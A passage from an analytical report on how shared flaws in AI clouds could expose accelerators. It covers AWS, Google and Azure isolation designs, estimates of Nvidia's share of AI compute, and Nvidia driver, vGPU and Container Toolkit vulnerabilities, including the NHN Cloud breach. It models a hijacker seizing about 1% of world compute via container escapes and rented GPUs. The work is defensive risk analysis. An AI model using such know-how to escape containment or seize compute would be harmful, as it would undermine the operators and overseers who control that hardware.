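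Such differences can make the same flaw affect clouds differently. L1 Terminal Fault, for example, was a processor flaw that could leak data between virtual machines. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* reports that some other hypervisors, such as Microsoft's Hyper-V, needed extensive changes to deal with it, while Nitro was immune because its hypervisor kept customers' memory out of its own address space. This is AWS's account of its own product.

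Google's design, Titanium, puts a security chip called Titan between a machine's stored firmware and the parts that start from it. According to Google (2024), a machine whose software fails the signature check cannot join the production network. Titan can also reject old versions that Google has withdrawn, including those withdrawn only because of bugs. On Google's own motherboards, the baseboard management controller (BMC) accepts only two encrypted protocols. When Google buys another company's server design, a separate processor relays the management traffic, so Google does not have to rely on that company's login system. Google's motherboards can recover from most firmware corruption, which would shorten an outage. Google also divides its services by region, so an intruder with access in one region needs further credentials to reach another.

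Microsoft moves Azure's management services off the main processors and onto a separate controller, Azure Boost. Microsoft says customers' workloads cannot run on these machines unless another chip, Cerberus, has verified the firmware and software. According to Microsoft, Azure's hypervisor still works with a privileged host operating system that has direct access to all the physical devices. An intruder in that operating system would therefore probably have more access than one in Nitro's hypervisor. The protections vary with the age of the machines. In *What's New in Azure Boost* (Uritsky, 2025), Microsoft introduced a new generation as a preview on one series of virtual machines, with wider coverage planned into 2026.

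### What these designs leave exposed

All three designs protect the host from its customers and the customers from each other. They do much less to protect customers from flaws in the software those customers run. Nitro's hypervisor assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, so Nvidia's driver runs in the guest. An attacker who compromises the driver may be able to copy the model's weights without compromising the host. A driver update that crashes every GPU job would stop customers' work at all three companies while the hosts kept running. Geer's argument therefore still holds for the accelerator and its software, where the clouds are most alike.

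Encryption does not fully close this gap. Google's confidential computing is meant to keep a virtual machine's data secret even from a malicious hypervisor, and it can cover data on a GPU. But the customer's software needs the data in readable form, so an attacker who controls that software can often read the data too.

The hosts themselves share some parts. Infosec Institute's *Cloud security* traces both Nitro's hypervisor and Google's to KVM, and Microsoft's to Hyper-V. Google removed unused parts of KVM and replaced QEMU, the program that usually emulates devices for it, so not every flaw in ordinary KVM systems would affect Google. Flaws in the code that remains common would still be serious. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, points out that a cloud can confine a program like QEMU to limit the damage from a break-in, but cannot do the same with KVM, which runs in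 the host's kernel. Birman and Schneider had earlier warned the Air Force that a hypervisor is one more shared component, and that whoever breaks it gets every server it hosts. For its security chips, Google uses Caliptra, an open-source design for checking a chip's firmware that Microsoft also contributes to.

AWS has gone furthest in trying to rule out flaws in its hypervisor. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi announced a small component that controls all access to customers' memory, and mathematical proofs that it keeps virtual machines apart. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 330,000 lines of computer-checked models and proofs. These proofs are much stronger evidence than testing, and they address Geer's worry directly, because any flaw they rule out cannot be shared or kept secret. So far, the component runs only on servers with Amazon's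 Graviton5 processor. The proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, work correctly. They do not yet cover the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs.

A custom design also creates a monoculture within each company. AWS can replace the software on its Nitro Cards and its hypervisor while customers' programs keep running. This makes repairs quick, but a bad update with a valid signature could spread just as quickly unless AWS released it in stages. Such a failure would be confined to AWS, which is still better than a flaw that every cloud shares.

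Most of the evidence for these protections comes from the companies that sell them. AWS reports that the security firm NCC Group has independently validated its approach, but a design review cannot show that every server follows the design. Smaller AI clouds generally can't afford to design their own cards, chips and hypervisors. Those that follow Nvidia's reference design rely on its BlueField cards, so Nvidia supplies both the accelerators and the cards that isolate them.

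## How much AI computing power runs on the same chips

The best estimates are that Nvidia chips made up roughly 60% to 65% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, much less than the common claim that nearly all advanced AI runs on them. If that claim were true, a flaw found only in Nvidia parts could bring *S*, the share of accelerators that carry the flawed part, close to 100%. Nvidia's share varied widely between companies, from nearly all of OpenAI's compute to about a fifth of Google's.

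### How Epoch AI counts chips

No manufacturer publishes a complete count of the AI chips it has delivered, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from accounts, company statements and analysts' reports. According to its *Methodology* for chip sales, Epoch splits the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter between chip models, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Blackwell chips are more powerful, so the model may slightly underestimate Nvidia's total computing power.

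Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch works from the accounts of Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and orders them from the factory. Epoch estimates how much Google pays Broadcom for TPUs, then divides by an estimated price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, Epoch relies mainly on a figure from Amazon, and it has the least confidence in this part of its data.

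These estimates can change substantially. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch raised its estimate of the total computing power of TPUs by 36%, mostly because it now thought Google had switched to more powerful TPUs sooner. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Each Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so this removed some 740,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 4% of the world total. A correction of that size raises Nvidia's share by about two percentage points.

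Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If Nvidia's estimated share is 63% but the figures for all its competitors are too low by a factor of 1.5, its true share is 53%. If those figures are too high by the same factor, its true share is 72%. Separate estimates are unlikely to all be that wrong in the same direction, so Nvidia's share is probably above half and well below 80%.

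The database also omits Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, which are few. It counts chips that manufacturers have delivered, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, but estimates that only 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Epoch doesn't assign smuggled chips to China, which distorts its estimates of who owns what but not the total, since Nvidia's revenue already includes them.

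### Nvidia's share of the total

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of all the AI computing power sold so far, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. The shares were similar in the last quarter of 2025. The table uses shipment figures from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic that covers the same five manufacturers as Epoch's database and uses the same unit, so it is probably not an independent check on Epoch's estimates. The last column leaves out Google and Amazon, which built their chips mainly for their own clouds.

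| Manufacturer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the total | Share without Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 89% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | – |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 7% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | – |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 4% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, a quarter of the world's AI computing power. TPUs account for almost four million of these, with a confidence interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. TPUs therefore made up just under a fifth of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is consistent with Nvidia having 60% to 65% and Amazon, AMD and Huawei sharing the remainder.

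TPU production has since grown quickly. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. That was twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments and half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025.

Even so, Nvidia may not be losing market share, because the whole market is growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that trend continued from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the table, manufacturers added about nine million in the third quarter of 2026. TPUs would then be 22% of that quarter's total, almost the same share as in the last quarter of 2025. Their share would be higher if growth slowed, and Epoch thinks growth may have slowed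 while Nvidia moved to its next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from Rubin by July 2026.

### Where figures of 80% to 95% come from

Much higher figures for Nvidia's share also circulate. They can be correct, but many cover only the merchant market, meaning chips that a manufacturer sells to other companies. Excluding Google and Amazon raises Nvidia's share of the shipments in the table from 65.5% to 89%. Also excluding Huawei, which sells mostly in China, raises it to 93%.

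Other figures measure revenue, which overstates Nvidia's share of computing power because its chips are expensive. Epoch estimates the price of an H100 at about $25,000 and that of a TPU v6e, which has 93% of the H100's rated speed, at $4,100. Nvidia's prices include a profit margin of roughly 75%, while Google pays Broadcom a price much closer to the cost of production. Epoch estimates that in the last quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s for $17 billion, and Google bought 173,000 TPU v6e chips for $0.7 billion. Nvidia's chips made up 96% of the combined spending but 81% of the combined computing power.

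This also makes forecasts hard to compare with Epoch's data. TheCCPress reports that Bank of America expects Nvidia's share in AI data centres to fall towards 75% by 2030, which is still higher than its share of computing power today. Computing power is the better measure for *S*, because an attacker who disables a chip removes its computing power, whatever the owner paid for it.

Another possible measure is how often researchers name each chip in their papers. Nvidia leads by a wide margin in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, and mentions of TPUs fell by 7% even as Google was building far more of them. Air Street Press warns that such counts are a poor guide to what closed AI labs use.

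### Who owns the chips

Epoch estimates how many Nvidia chips each owner has by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's spending on equipment and buildings. The totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle below come from longform.social, which republishes Epoch's figures. The site lists AMD as the supplier of half of Amazon's capacity, but this must be a mistake for Nvidia, because according to Epoch, Nvidia supplied most of the computing power of every hyperscaler except Google.

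| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the world | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | TPUs, about a fifth Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% | Nvidia and Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | 5% | Huawei and Nvidia |
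| Everyone else | about 5 million | 24% | mostly Nvidia |

Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of computing power in China, after the United States tightened its export controls. As a side effect of the controls, a flaw in Nvidia chips is now less dangerous to Chinese companies than to most American ones.

The ownership data also indicate how many Nvidia chips are in servers designed by AWS, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue to Microsoft and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. If revenue is a fair guide to computing power, around three-fifths of the Nvidia capacity sold that year went to other owners. Meta, with 13%, is large enough to design its own defences, but many of the rest are smaller clouds that rely on standard parts. The three big clouds' protections can therefore lower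 *R*, the share of affected chips that an attacker can reach, for at most about two-fifths of Nvidia's recent output.

### Which chips the leading developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google and Meta give their AI labs only part of what they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the hardware five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column gives the largest share of each developer's hardware that a flaw found only in Nvidia parts could affect.

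| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Ceiling for an Nvidia-only flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | close to 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | about 20%, if its mix matches Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 58% at most |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | most of the fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | close to 100% |

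The figure for OpenAI is partly an assumption. OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centres but not a list of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts that power into computing capacity by assuming that OpenAI has the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. OpenAI rented some TPUs in 2025, so Nvidia's true share was a little below 100%.

Nvidia chips made up less than 58% of Anthropic's estimated computing power at the end of 2025, perhaps much less. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana alone provided 42% of the total, with Trainium2 chips equal to about 500,000 H100s. Anthropic also rented Trainium chips elsewhere, along with TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

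The five developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI used only Nvidia chips and DeepMind and Anthropic used none, Nvidia's share was 55%. If DeepMind and Anthropic were instead at their ceilings for Nvidia chips, it was 71%. So frontier developers depended on Nvidia about as much as the rest of the world did, and two of the top three had large fleets of other chips. The five fleets made up less than half of all AI compute in operation, so a flaw could disable most of the world's accelerators and still leave a leading developer such as DeepMind mostly unharmed.

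### Orders for the next few years

Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, made before its stock market listing, points to a shift towards TPUs. *AI*, a newsletter post about Google's chips (Parekh, 2026), lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion in commitments to Google Cloud. Anthropic also expects it could spend another $125–150 billion on TPUs from 2028 to 2031. The post puts the total at roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's nearly $800 billion in commitments.

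The shift is less certain than that sum suggests. The filing does not specify how much of the Google Cloud money is for TPUs, and the last item is possible spending rather than a commitment. Only the Broadcom leases, about a fifth of the total, are definitely for TPUs. But the sum may understate the computing power involved, since Google's Ironwood TPU gives up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis also reports that Anthropic has committed to over a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 and renting the rest. If all of them are Ironwood chips, they equal about 2.3 million H100s, nearly twice Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

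Anthropic is buying other chips too. Its agreement with Amazon aims for one gigawatt of Trainium capacity in 2026, and it has rented all of SpaceXAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) describes the $800 billion as contracts for both TPUs and GPUs. Most of this capacity is still to come. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments would last 20 years.

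OpenAI has depended almost entirely on Nvidia chips but is now diversifying. Parekh cites a report in The Information that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, and OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead work on adapting its best models to them. It also has agreements for chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and has its own chip, Jalapeño, which Broadcom helped to develop. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Broadcom's chief executive as saying that shipments of Jalapeño will continue.

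Even so, Nvidia chips will probably make up most of OpenAI's fleet for years. According to Parekh, Huang wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Broadcom has committed to 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chip in 2027, according to VectorShift's record of a call with analysts. OpenAI expects its total capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. If that means 12 gigawatts, its own chip would supply about 11% of the total.

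Oracle, whose AI fleet is mostly Nvidia chips, announced in October 2026 that it would offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027. It will be the first major cloud other than Google's to offer them. This should lower Oracle's exposure to Nvidia flaws, but Oracle has not disclosed how many TPUs it is buying.

### The ceiling on S

For a flaw that exists only in Nvidia parts, *S* can be no higher than Nvidia's share of accelerators, about 65% worldwide. This limit doesn't apply to flaws in software that runs on every type of chip. To affect more than half of all accelerators, an Nvidia-only flaw would have to hit at least 77% of Nvidia's. An attacker could do this by reaching 88% of them, if 88% of those were unpatched. If Nvidia's share is 60% instead, the attacker would need to hit 83% of its chips.

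The ceiling limits an outage more than a hijacking. If every Nvidia chip in the world stopped at once, the equivalent of about seven million H100s would still work, and Google's TPUs would provide more than half of that capacity. The owners would keep their lead, though Google would have most of the working compute. If an attacker instead took control of every Nvidia chip, it would have nearly twice as much compute as all the remaining owners together. In the extreme case where 1% of the world's accelerators is enough, a hijacker would need only about 1.5% of Nvidia's.

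Many flaws could affect only a smaller share of computing power because they are limited to some of Nvidia's chips. The 4.3 million Hopper chips in Epoch's model provided just over a fifth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, so a flaw limited to that generation could not have affected most accelerators. The share it could affect also falls each year as owners add newer chips. A flaw that first appears in a new generation affects almost no computing power at first, but its share grows as deliveries increase.

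TPUs are becoming a second shared platform. Until recently nearly all of them were in Google's own data centres, so Google could find and repair a flaw by itself. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* quotes Google's finance chief as saying that deliveries to customers' data centres began in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle also use TPUs, so Google will have to get a fix to several operators, as Nvidia does now. A flaw found only in TPUs could affect about a fifth of the world's AI compute, which is less than a majority but far more than the 1% in the extreme hijacking case.

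Anthropic uses a mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so part of its fleet should keep running if one platform fails. However, a thief needs a flaw in only one of the three.

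## Flaws in Nvidia's drivers, virtualisation and container software

Nvidia's driver runs on nearly every Nvidia accelerator in use, so a flaw in it could bring *S* close to its 65% ceiling. The damage would be greatest where Nvidia's code is also the barrier between customers on the same server.

### Whole GPUs and shared GPUs

A cloud that rents out virtual machines can give each one a whole GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. The driver then runs inside the virtual machine, so compromising it should not by itself give control of the host. However, a GPU can read and write a server's memory without going through the processor, so a customer who controls the driver could try to point the GPU at memory belonging to the host or to another customer. A unit called the IOMMU checks each request and blocks any outside the virtual machine's own memory. Escaping the virtual machine should therefore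 take a second flaw, for example in the hypervisor, the IOMMU's settings or the GPU's firmware.

Passthrough is wasteful for customers who need only part of a GPU. Nvidia sells virtual GPU (vGPU) software that divides one chip among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own guest driver. A program on the host, the Virtual GPU Manager, handles the guests' requests. The Manager has high privileges and takes input from every customer on the server, including hostile ones. If it mishandles a malformed request, one customer may be able to break into the host.

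GCVE (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the Manager, CVE-2025-23284, that a malicious guest could use to overflow a buffer and possibly run its own code. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated the potential technical impact as total, but knew of no exploitation and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack. Automation matters because compromising a whole fleet would require repeating the attack on thousands of servers. However, CISA recorded its judgement only three days after the flaw became public, when few people had had time to try.

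Containers on one machine share even more, because they all call the same copy of the driver. Both the driver and the Container Toolkit are part of the barrier between customers, unless the cloud runs each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine.

Cloud providers do not generally publish how much of their capacity is shared between customers. Shared capacity is probably a small part of the largest clusters, because frontier labs rent entire servers, need thousands of whole GPUs at once and have no reason to split one. Sharing is more useful for small models, short experiments and services that run other companies' models. Flaws in the software that divides GPUs therefore threaten many customers but perhaps only a small part of the world's computing power.

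### Escapes through the Container Toolkit

The security company Wiz has found several flaws in the Container Toolkit. Wiz disclosed the first, CVE-2024-0132, in 2024. When a container starts, the toolkit makes some of the host's Nvidia files available inside it. The toolkit checked those files first, but a malicious container could change what a file name referred to between the check and the use. The toolkit could then give the container access to the host's file system, which would let the attacker take over the machine.

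Nvidia released a fix in September 2024, but a variation of the attack still worked. A second fix followed in February 2025, under the new identifier CVE-2025-23359. Between the two fixes, operators who had promptly installed the first were still vulnerable and had little reason to suspect it. An inventory would have listed their machines as patched, so using such records to estimate *U*, the unpatched share, would have produced a figure that was far too low.

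Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which has a CVSS score of 9.0. The part of the toolkit that runs on the host accepted some settings chosen by whoever built the container. An attacker could use one of these settings to make the toolkit load the attacker's code and run it on the host with full privileges. A three-line build file was enough to create the malicious container.

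The attack required no guessing, so it should have worked the same way on every vulnerable machine without causing the crashes that alert owners. That reliability would matter as much as the high score to a hijacker who wanted many servers at once.

An attacker with full control of a host can read, steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on it. A few months earlier, Wiz researchers had used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at DigitalOcean and at Replicate, which runs AI models for other companies. Wiz advises operators to separate customers with at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine. If only one customer uses the server, an attacker gains much less from an escape, because there is no other customer's data to take.

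Staying up to date does not always protect operators. CVE-2025-23266 affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, but before version 1.17.5 only installations that used one particular mode were vulnerable. Operators who did not use that mode were therefore safe from this flaw on version 1.17.4 and became vulnerable when they updated to 1.17.5. Nvidia received Wiz's report on 17 May 2025, during the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and published its security bulletin 59 days later. Anyone else who had found the flaw by then could have used it against all the vulnerable machines.

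### What the 37% figure counts

News coverage of CVE-2025-23266 also cited Wiz's figure that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. This is most likely the share of the organisations Wiz scans that had at least one vulnerable copy of the toolkit, because Wiz sells software that scans its customers' cloud accounts and gave them a ready-made search for vulnerable copies in "their environment". The figure does not measure how much of the world's AI hardware was affected.

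The share of organisations vulnerable to a flaw can differ greatly from the share of GPUs it affects. For example, among 100 organisations, 99 might have eight GPUs each and one might have 10,000. If 37 of the 100 are vulnerable and all 37 are small, the flaw affects at most 296 of the 10,792 GPUs, or about 3%. If the large one is among the 37, the flaw could affect 95%.

Wiz's customers may not be typical either. Many are ordinary companies that use some AI, whereas a handful of developers and cloud companies control much of the world's AI compute. An organisation with the toolkit may run only containers it built itself, on machines it shares with nobody. The 37% is good evidence that the toolkit is widely used, but it does not measure *S* for accelerators, and it cannot be used to estimate *R*, the share that an attacker could reach.

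### The September 2026 bulletin

On 30 September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in a single bulletin. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), 98 of them were in the display driver, which also runs data centre GPUs. The other 16 were in the vGPU software, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports. One of these, CVE-2026-47574, affects the Linux version of the Virtual GPU Manager and has a CVSS score of 9.9, the highest in the bulletin.

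The two reports together give a breakdown by severity. The vGPU figures in the table come from subtracting the driver's flaws from the total.

| Severity | Display driver | vGPU software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 63 | 13 | 76 |
| Medium | 35 | 2 | 37 |
| All | 98 | 16 | 114 |

In the vGPU software, 14 of the 16 flaws (88%) were rated high or critical, compared with 64% of those in the driver. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because a flaw in software that separates customers can harm people who never ran the attacker's program, and CVSS gives extra weight to flaws that cross such a boundary.

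Many of the driver's flaws were memory errors, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a task or using memory that the program had already released. Security NEXT reports that the flaws are in the driver's kernel components, firmware and other parts, and that possible effects include crashes, information leaks and attackers running their own code. Few machines would have had all 114, because some flaws affect only Windows or only Linux, and which ones apply also depends on how the owner uses the GPU. HardverFokusz.hu presents the release mainly as an update for Maxwell, Pascal and Volta chips, which are older than the Hopper and Blackwell generations that make up most of Nvidia's AI capacity.

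Nvidia's previous large driver bulletin, in May 2026, listed 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, so September's total was about eight times as high. A bulletin counts only the flaws that somebody has found and Nvidia has fixed, and most of September's had presumably been in the software for some time, so the increase doesn't mean that the driver had become less secure. The longer list could mean that Nvidia is searching harder, which would support the argument that defenders can clean up a common system. It also suggests that anyone who searched before Nvidia did could have found many flaws.

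The worst of the May flaws, CVE-2026-24187, was rated 8.8. *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to members of OSG, a network that pools the computers of research institutions, lists three branches of the Linux driver as affected. Nvidia maintains several branches at once so that cautious operators can stay on an older one and still receive fixes. But it develops the branches from common code, so two clouds on different branches would still have had the same flaw, and *S* for Linux machines with Nvidia GPUs was probably high.

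AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* also lists the same flaw in both the driver that runs inside a customer's virtual machine and the Virtual GPU Manager that runs on the host. A customer's machine and its host can therefore share a flaw even when they run different Nvidia products. A single attack might still not break both, because a program inside the virtual machine might be unable to trigger the flaw in the Manager.

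Flaws in the driver are much harder for attackers to reach. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15 flaws in May and classifies them as requiring local access, which means the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. At least one also requires high privileges there. Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 as low severity, while Nvidia labels most of them high. Both ratings are reasonable for different purposes, because a driver flaw may give attackers full control of a machine they are already on but does not help them get onto it from the internet.

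### The breach at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud, the cloud subsidiary of the South Korean internet company NHN, says the November 2026 attack on it began with a flaw in an Nvidia driver. Its National AI Data Center in Gwangju opened in October 2023 and serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*). In August 2026, it added Nvidia B300 GPUs, a recent Blackwell model, to the site.

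The first intrusion attempt took place at about 5:25 a.m. on Sunday 29 November, according to the Korean newspaper Herald Business, which cited NHN Cloud's notice (이, 2026, *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”*). The attacker got into a container, and the company later found malware on some hypervisors. It also found that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside servers. The company confirmed the breach six days later, on 5 December, according to KBY Technologies. Most reports date the public notice to 6 December, though Herald Business dates it to the 7th.

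NHN Cloud blocked the outside addresses the attacker had used and isolated the machines that served as relays. It also applied security patches, replaced credentials and reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency. It is notifying affected customers individually and has set up a channel for compensation claims.

Reports differ on what the attacker obtained. Faisal writes that the content of services on the affected virtual machines was exposed. A Chinese report, 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), describes that content only as at risk of exposure. The more cautious account fits the evidence better, because a record of communication with an outside server doesn't show what was sent. As of 7 December, NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal information, but a model's weights are not personal information, so the company's statement doesn't rule out the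 theft of a model.

NHN Cloud has not disclosed the CVE number or the driver version involved, so Nvidia's other customers cannot tell from the notice whether they have the same flaw. NHN Cloud also has not said how many customers were affected, who the attacker was or what privileges the attacker needed.

The notice describes a driver flaw as the way into the container, which is puzzling because flaws like those Nvidia fixed in May help an attacker who can already run a program on the machine. Perhaps the attacker was a paying customer, or first got in through something else that NHN Cloud has not mentioned. NHN Cloud may also be using "driver" loosely for other Nvidia software, although KBY Technologies notes that the company has not linked the breach to the Container Toolkit.

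It is also unclear how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. The driver flaw could have been enough if the container used the physical host's own driver, but not if it ran inside a virtual machine. In either case, the attacker may have needed no further flaw. According to 东方财富网, NHN Cloud shut down an interface to a management tool that it had confirmed as compromised, and revoked credentials that it suspected had leaked. Anyone with an administrator's credentials can often log in to other machines without exploiting another flaw. That would also explain how malware reached more than one hypervisor, which an escape from a single container would not do by itself. This is only an inference from the company's response, but if it is correct, much of the damage came from how NHN Cloud managed access, and other operators of the same driver may manage access differently.

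Whether a patch existed matters even more for other clouds. If Nvidia did not yet know about the flaw, every operator running that driver version was exposed on 29 November, and *U* was 1. If it was one of the flaws in the September bulletin, operators had 60 days to install the fix. Spider's Web's *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026) attributes the breach to a failure to update drivers, but the published details do not support this. NHN Cloud applied patches afterwards, but it has not identified them, and they may have fixed something else.

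The breach appears to have been small relative to the world's AI compute, and even to NHN Cloud's own. The company's large cluster of 7,656 Nvidia B200 chips is in Seoul, according to *엔비디아 칩 7656장 열기, 물로 식힌다* (한, 2026), which was based on a visit in August. Reports of the breach place it only in Gwangju. Even if the attacker had taken the whole Seoul cluster, that would be about 19,000 H100-equivalents (counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s), or less than 0.1% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

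### What an attacker needs in order to reach many machines

In these cases, the flaws that did the most damage to a machine were not the easiest for strangers to reach. For comparison, the table includes the flaw in Nvidia's monitoring tool that Markovic reported.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool (CVE-2026-47483) | A connection to an exposed server | A crash of the monitoring tool |
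| Driver (CVE-2026-24187) | A program already on the machine | Control of that operating system |
| Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) | A container that the host agrees to run | Control of the host |
| Virtual GPU Manager (CVE-2026-47574) | Probably a virtual machine on a shared GPU | Probably control of the host |
| NHN Cloud's driver flaw | Undisclosed | Access to a container, then hypervisors by an unknown route |

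The simplest way to exploit the flaws in the middle rows is to become a customer. A container escape then gives the attacker more computing power mainly when customers share a server. If eight customers share a server with eight GPUs, an attacker who rents one GPU and escapes to the host controls all eight. If the attacker rents the whole server, or has a virtual machine with passthrough, the flaw adds little to what the attacker already rents.

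In the extreme hijacking case, the attacker needs about 1% of the world's accelerators, equivalent to 200,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If customers shared H100 servers in this way, the attacker would have to rent one GPU on each of 25,000 servers. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost $75,000 an hour, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. Finding enough suitable servers would be harder. All 25,000 would have to be shared, vulnerable and have a free GPU, and the clouds decide where each customer's job runs and might notice a sudden rush of orders. Hijacking half of the world's accelerators the same way would require 1.25 million such servers. If the largest clusters mostly serve one customer per server, there are probably far fewer than that.

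An attacker could reach many more servers from each rental by using stolen credentials or management tools to move from the first server to others in the same cloud, as may have happened at NHN Cloud. But one cloud's credentials do not normally work at another, so the attacker would have to start again with each provider.

Wiz carried out the same kind of attack at both Replicate and DigitalOcean, and Nanos and colleagues did so at several of the clouds they tested. These are the closest cases to a shared flaw reaching more than one provider. The researchers attacked as customers, one provider at a time, and did not try to hold many machines at once. Such an attack would be enough for a thief looking for a poorly protected copy of a model. OSG's warning shows that many institutions had to fix the same driver flaw at the same time, but it doesn't show that anyone used the flaw to attack them.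 The NHN Cloud breach was a criminal intrusion, but no report connects it to a second provider.

With a corrupted container, an attacker might not need to rent from each cloud. Wiz points out that an attacker can reach a vulnerable host that isn't exposed to the internet by tricking a developer into running a malicious container, or by tampering with one in the repository where customers fetch it. Customers of different clouds often build on the same public containers, so a single altered one could carry an attack to several providers, and even to an AI lab's dedicated servers. The attack would spread gradually, as each customer downloaded the new version, and developers who keep their own checked copies would avoid it. That would give owners time to react to a hijacking, but it would hinder a thief less, because the thief could copy models from each cloud as the container arrived.

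## Flaws below the operating system

When someone exploits a flaw in a driver or a container tool, the operator can install a fix and wipe the machine. That may not be enough if the flaw is in the server's firmware, memory or processor. Malicious firmware remains after the operating system is reinstalled, and security agents cannot detect it because they run above it. Repairs usually take the server out of service, and a weakness in a chip's physical design may last until the owner replaces the chip. Flaws at this level would be most useful to a hijacker, who has to keep control while the owners try to regain it. But they are also harder to reach than flaws in the software that customers use every day.

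### The MegaRAC flaw

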